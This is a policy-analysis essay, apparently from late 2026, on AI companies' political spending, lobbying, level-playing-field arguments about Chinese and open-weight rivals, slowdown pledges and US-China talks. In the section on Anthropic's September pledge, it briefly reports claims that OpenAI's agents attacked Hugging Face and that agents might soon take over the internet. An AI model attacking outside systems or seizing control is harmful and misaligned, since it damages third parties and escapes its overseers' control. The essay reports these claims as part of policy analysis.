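The totals for the two networks come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes Meta's committees, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes AnthroPAC.

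Leading the Future presents its aim as national regulation. One of its strategists, Zac Moffatt, said it backed candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal system. The nonprofit also urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Since that framework would not have replaced California's duties for frontier developers, the network was asking for uniform rules, but not ones that would make careless competitors adopt safeguards. The network has also said it supports some regulation to protect children and privacy.

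Press accounts of the donations name Brockman and his wife, not OpenAI. A donation from a company's president is not a statement by the company, and Brockman may not have approved every campaign his money paid for. But he is a senior executive and among the network's biggest donors, so members of Congress could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's blueprint or his donations better reflected the company's priorities. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. His comment was about the results and doesn't show that he disagreed with the network's aims.

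*Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated $20 million of company money in February. Scripps News later reported that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit had come from Anthropic. That is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in nine months. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, which conflicts with Bloomberg Government's headline. The restriction may have had little effect on the campaigns, because if Anthropic's $40 million paid for policy work that the nonprofit would have done anyway, it freed other donors' money for candidates.

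Anthropic's $40 million in donations is stronger evidence that it wants regulation than a press release would be, because a company is unlikely to spend that much on a cause it doesn't want to succeed. But the donations don't show why it wants regulation. In the earlier example of two firms, company A would pay up to 1 for either a rule that makes the industry safer or one that only damages its competitor.

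### How the networks treated authors of frontier rules

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, as its first target. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in a New York City congressional district. The network announced its campaign against him in November 2025, before the governor had signed the bill. Lau and colleagues reported that the network called the bill an example of "patchwork" state laws that would slow American progress and "open the door for China to win".

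If the network mainly wanted equal rules, it could have asked Congress to enact Bores's safety requirements nationwide. That would have dealt with the patchwork of state laws, and New York's law already covered Chinese developers that offered frontier models in the state. The network's affiliate backed the White House framework instead.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected frontier rules. The spending against Bores may still have served as a warning to legislators considering similar state laws. Sledge says the AI committees follow the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies.

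The campaign is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position on state laws. In the month of the primary, OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws, and in September Lehane wrote that the company had supported the RAISE Act. But Brockman's donations helped fund the campaign against Bores, the act's author. OpenAI can point out that its president's money is his own, and it might have accepted the law without wanting Bores in Congress. It could have made its position clearer by publicly defending the law during the campaign.

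Leading the Future treated Jay Obernolte differently. It supported him in his June primary in California and referred to "proven legislative champions" who had shown leadership on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He and Trahan released their draft of the FRONTIER Act two days after the primary, so the network can't have been responding to the published text, and its support for him does not count as support for the bill. Its treatment of sponsors of a revised bill that keeps the audits and lets stricter state laws survive would be a more informative test.

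The advertisements reveal little about what the donors wanted. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network also backed, called him a "MAGA warrior". Both examples come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). A voter who saw either advertisement would have learned nothing about rules for frontier AI, so a winning candidate could hardly claim that voters had endorsed the donors' view of those rules.

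After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. Among those races, they spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost.

### What the trade associations asked for

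TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July but did not ask Congress to pass it. Its president, Linda Moore, said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. She called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and promised to keep working with the sponsors. On the scale used for companies, this counts as backing the principle.

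Moore had been warmer about Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that she said TechNet was "grateful" for his leadership, and that a Meta spokesperson also commended him. The difference in tone suggests that TechNet was more comfortable with a bill that relaxed rules than with one that added them, but it is weak evidence because associations usually thank politicians they hope to influence.

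The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has campaigned harder for a single national rulebook. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. These figures cover all kinds of AI laws, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace state duties in only three areas, so the figures are of little use for estimating what frontier developers would save under that bill.

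CCIA has also opposed individual state laws. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was whether the country had a harmonized approach. He cited laws that require websites to check users' ages but limit the personal information they can collect to do so. Keith reports that Schruers also thought inconsistent rules would be especially costly for small businesses. Neither point was about competitors escaping the rules.

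Neither association appears to have taken a public position on Trahan's floor preemption. A floor would not give Schruers the single standard he described, because states could still add stricter rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested on the same panel that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Companies could then follow a largely uniform standard without a general ban on state rules, at least until a state adopted something stricter. Accepting that proposal would show that CCIA cared more about uniformity than about lighter duties.

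### Google, Meta and the outside auditor

Google and Meta are members of CCIA's European branch. On 29 September, both signed the White House accord, which commits them to having an outside auditor. Two months later, Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply. He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

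The two positions are compatible, because an audit under a voluntary accord is less risky for a company than one under a law that allows fines. Still, the members' promise weakens any claim that audits must wait until everyone agrees on a standard. A company's own published framework would supply much of the standard for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. Schruers's objection applies better to the IVO assessment, which calls for more judgement.

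An association can also be more supportive of a bill than its members are. TechNet, which represents Google, welcomed the FRONTIER Act while Google stayed silent on it.

Companies can fairly answer that an association does not speak for every member on every issue. Most members of a large association will never train a frontier model. A firm that sells software in 50 states may care a lot about having a single rulebook and very little about audits of frontier developers, so the association may push for the rulebook and neglect audits. Members can also disagree with their association, as Amazon and Google had already done when they signed the EU Code soon after CCIA's European branch criticized it.

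But this defence also lets a company benefit from lobbying it doesn't have to justify. If an association weakens an audit requirement, every covered member saves money, including one that has publicly praised audits. A member that really disagrees can tell the bill's sponsors so in a public letter, or leave the association, as Anthropic was doing in September over chip export controls.

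## How far must a level playing field reach?

The chip export controls over which Anthropic and its trade association disagreed would hold back developers in China. Those developers also come up in many arguments about safety rules, because a law can cover every AI laboratory in California, or in the whole United States, and still leave out a competitor abroad. A company that asks for a level playing field can almost always name a competitor that the latest bill doesn't cover. It may name one because that competitor has become a real threat, or because the company doesn't want the bill.

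The table lists five groups of competitors that companies have named, from narrowest to widest. The last row comes from a July 2026 Axios article, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

| Competitors | Who raised them, and when | What they said | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories in one state | Anthropic, September 2025 | Mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field" | Supported California's SB 53 |
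| All American laboratories | Amodei, September 2026 | Rules for all of them would also reach unwilling companies | Supported federal regulation |
| American companies, as rivals of European ones | Mistral and Aleph Alpha, late 2023 | Heavy duties would leave them far behind American and Chinese companies | Opposed the EU's planned duties for foundation models |
| Chinese developers | OpenAI, August 2025 | Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" | Sought a way around separate duties in California |
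| Open-weight models | OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | Powerful open-weight models carry risks of their own | OpenAI used the point to call for a national framework |

Companies did not bring up these groups of competitors in order of size. Altman warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might let China move ahead, more than two years before California passed SB 53. Companies knew about most of these competitors early on and cited different ones when they discussed different rules, rather than discovering a wider market each time a legislature covered a narrower one. The comparison between American and European companies has run in both directions, since American officials later accused the EU of favouring its own firms.

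### Has the condition moved?

Suppose a company opposes a state law in 2024 because rivals in other states would escape it. In 2026 Congress proposes the same duties for the whole country, and the company objects that a rival in China would escape them. The company may be sincere, though it looks as if it has changed its condition to avoid the rule. In the earlier example with a third company, the two bound companies had good reason to oppose the rule if the outsider took 1.5 from each of them, but not if it took 0.5. An outsider could easily go from taking 0.5 to taking 1.5 in two years.

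If the company already knew about the Chinese rival in 2024, it could have mentioned the rival then. But the rival may have been too small to matter at the time and have since gained customers or more capable models. If the rival was already well known and hasn't grown, the company has probably changed its condition.

The best evidence of a company's sincerity is how it responds when a legislature extends the rule to the new competitor. A sincere company accepts the rule, or at least stops objecting to its coverage. But this evidence is available only after legislators write the extension, and no legislature can bind a Chinese developer in every market where it competes.

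A company can also drop its condition that a rule bind a particular competitor. If it does so while that competitor is getting stronger, the competitor was probably not the company's main reason for resisting the rule.

### Chinese developers

American developers have known about their Chinese competitors for years. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Amodei accepted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's models had come close to American ones in some respects. He thought many claims about the threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", and used the release to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. OpenAI cited Chinese companies in its letter to California that August.

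Chinese developers are also strong enough to matter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American laboratories. Americans use Chinese models too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research". But a researcher who downloads free weights may never have been a paying customer of OpenAI, so this use doesn't show how much business American companies have lost.

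In September 2026, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules without making them depend on what China did. This change in OpenAI's position is hard to explain if China was its main concern, because no new American law had bound Chinese developers since his letter to California, and those developers had hardly become weaker. OpenAI may have come to take the risks more seriously, as he said, or it may have used China in 2025 mainly as another argument against state laws. Either way, Congress doesn't have to bind Chinese developers everywhere before OpenAI will support federal rules in principle.

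Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead over China rather than a level playing field. In a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, it recommends that policymakers tighten controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories and stop them from distilling American models, so that democracies gain "a commanding lead". These measures would hold Chinese developers back without requiring them to test their models or publish safety plans. A company can want both this lead and strict rules at home, because a larger lead gives it more time to follow the rules. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei argued in his November essay that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

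The Trump administration has asked for something closer to equal treatment. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models, so equal treatment would not have required anything of developers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which covers foreign developers that do business with the United States, there would be some standards to apply equally.

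### Open-weight models

In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei's argument is about safety, because a developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of regulatory capture, because rules on open models could protect the largest companies from competitors that release them. Both could be right, since Amodei's description of open weights is accurate and companies that sell access to closed models would gain from restrictions on free open ones.

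The same duty can affect open and closed models very differently. An open-weight developer can comply with a law that requires every developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. But if the law also requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, only a closed developer can comply, and the law in effect bans open releases at the frontier. That may be justified if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a closed developer would be misleading people if it defended the withdrawal requirement simply as equal treatment.

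OpenAI was less hostile to open models than the warnings might suggest. It publishes some of its own, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but OpenAI hadn't explained how open models would fit into it. OpenAI also complained about distillation, which American officials regard as theft when Chinese companies do it. Supporters of open models fear that a crackdown could restrict even independently built models.

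By September, Lehane was more specific, writing that frontier safety rules should not become open-weight policy. He cited an industry letter supporting American open models, which OpenAI had signed, and added that open models can help defend computer systems and serve customers who need to keep their data on their own machines. This is at most a partial reversal of what OpenAI said in July, because a rule based on capability would still cover an open model that reached the frontier, while exempting cheaper, less capable ones.

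That exemption weakens any claim that American companies can't accept rules unless the rules also bind publishers of cheap open models. Many such models come from China, and OpenAI's proposal would exempt most of them. Lehane expects open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier", but the frontier will probably have advanced by then. OpenAI would contradict its own proposal if it later opposed a bill for exempting open models well behind the frontier.

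According to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Axios mentions no difference in which developers the two versions would cover, so the companies seem to have disagreed about how strict the rule should be, not about which rivals it should bind. By September, OpenAI was supporting independent audits in Massachusetts.

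### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Chinese competition is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a safety test, because a developer can finish a test in weeks. The strength of the objection also depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader and so face less wind. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and obtain stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now.

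Suppose distillation and related methods give a Chinese laboratory six months of progress. If American companies test each new model privately for six extra months, the Chinese laboratory has to wait six months longer for a model to learn from. The gap may then hardly change, although American customers would also get new models later. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further advance takes several times as much computation as the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half its progress.

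Amodei wrote in September that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two". To gain one extra year, American companies would have to give up 12 months of progress. A Chinese competitor that kept its usual pace would overtake them, because it is only six or seven months behind. If it could no longer follow American work closely, the American lead might be long enough for one extra year but not for two. These are rough estimates, and the competitor would probably slow down too if it had less to copy.

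In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk from superintelligent AI very low would require many years of slowdown, much more than the American lead allows, and therefore probably an international agreement. ChinaTalk's author concludes that the United States could regulate without one. The two conclusions are compatible if ChinaTalk's author means modest delays and Lifland means a long halt. Citing China gives a developer a strong case against a pause of several years but a weak one against a few months of testing.

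### Anthropic's February policy and its September pledge

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep risks acceptable whatever others did. It now promises to unilaterally delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic already competed with OpenAI and Google when it made the earlier commitment, and could have attached the same condition then. All three companies had since become stronger, and more capable models need more expensive safeguards, which makes acting alone more costly. That is a real change, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had been able to afford its existing safeguards and that careless rivals had not yet pushed a careful developer out of the lead. It therefore gave up the promise because of a disadvantage it expected but had not yet suffered.

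Anthropic has been fairly consistent about accepting rules that cover its competitors. In January, a month before the rewrite, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the risks would require voluntary action by companies and binding action by governments. In June, Anthropic proposed giving a government agency the power to block dangerous models from any sufficiently large developer, including itself. It has not said whether it would accept the narrower power in the FRONTIER Act.

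On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. He said he wanted the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Outside evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but admitting them would not by itself slow Anthropic.

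Altman replied the same day that the evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same", Financial Express reports in *‘We must slow the pace’*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman backed one measure and the general aim, while Musk did not commit his company to anything.

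OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within hours and without a law, although the universality argument implies that it would take advantage of Anthropic's restraint. In November, Amodei offered an explanation for this kind of response. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that goes first can gain staff and perhaps customers. In the two-firm example, adopting a safeguard alone would then bring in business instead of costing 3 in sales.

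That probably works for evaluators because they are cheap compared with the value of a frontier model. It would work less well for a six-month delay, which gives customers time to leave. The evaluators have also turned out to be more of a burden than the pledges suggested. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes that the companies are not giving them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could set a minimum level of access, so that no company could gain by offering less than its rivals.

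Anthropic's commercial position makes its call for a slowdown harder to interpret. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay. A limit on the speed of progress could help a leader by making it harder for others to catch up. But the leader would also have to slow down, and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before any competitor did. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

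Amodei is less willing to accept a complete pause. In November he called one "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. A verified agreement that included China would remove the first objection but not the other two, which don't depend on who else pauses. Amodei has not said plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and thezvi asks him to do so.

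He also wrote, with no condition about competitors, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But the February policy lets Anthropic continue without a strong safety case once it has lost its lead. The two statements concern different situations, because a developer can fail to show that one model is safe without concluding that no model could be. Anthropic hasn't explained how it would tell these situations apart under pressure from a competitor.

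### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two months before Amodei's essay, employees of several frontier laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". When thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. They wanted a verifiable way for all the companies to slow down together, and did not ask any employer to act alone.

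The companies' endorsements support only a principle, since the letter is not a bill and does not specify who would inspect data centres or punish a company that cheated. The employees who signed it also cannot commit their employers to anything. Still, the letter makes it harder for a company to dismiss a coordinated slowdown as an outsider's idea, because its signatories build the models.

As of early December, there appeared to be no system that would let every company verify that the others had slowed down. The closest practical step was the use of embedded evaluators, who work only at companies that admit them.

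### Talks between the United States and China

A worldwide rule would need the agreement of at least the American and Chinese governments. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would hold talks on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in nearly the same words, but called the subject AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The governments agreed to exchange views and information, but accepted no limits on what their companies could build.

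Even the incident channel depends on domestic rules that the United States doesn't fully have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. California already requires such reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. A developer that opposed a federal reporting requirement until China adopted one would therefore help prevent the arrangement it was waiting for.

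A treaty that slowed AI development would be much harder to check. Amodei's September essay proposed four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He modelled one of them, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, on the Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. The column also cites a mathematical model of two competing powers. In one version, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, a problem inspections could solve. In another, the trailing power would use any pause to catch up, so a promise from the leader would not be enough.

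The two governments have shown little interest in a slowdown. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In November, while in China for an economic summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping did agree there that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

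As of 17 November, the promised AI talks had not taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In early December, it was unclear whether the talks had been held. A company that will accept a rule only when it also binds China can therefore expect a long wait.

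OpenAI and Anthropic don't attach that condition to national safety rules. Lehane wrote that the United States needs credible standards at home if it wants to lead internationally, much as Altman had told the Senate in 2023. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.
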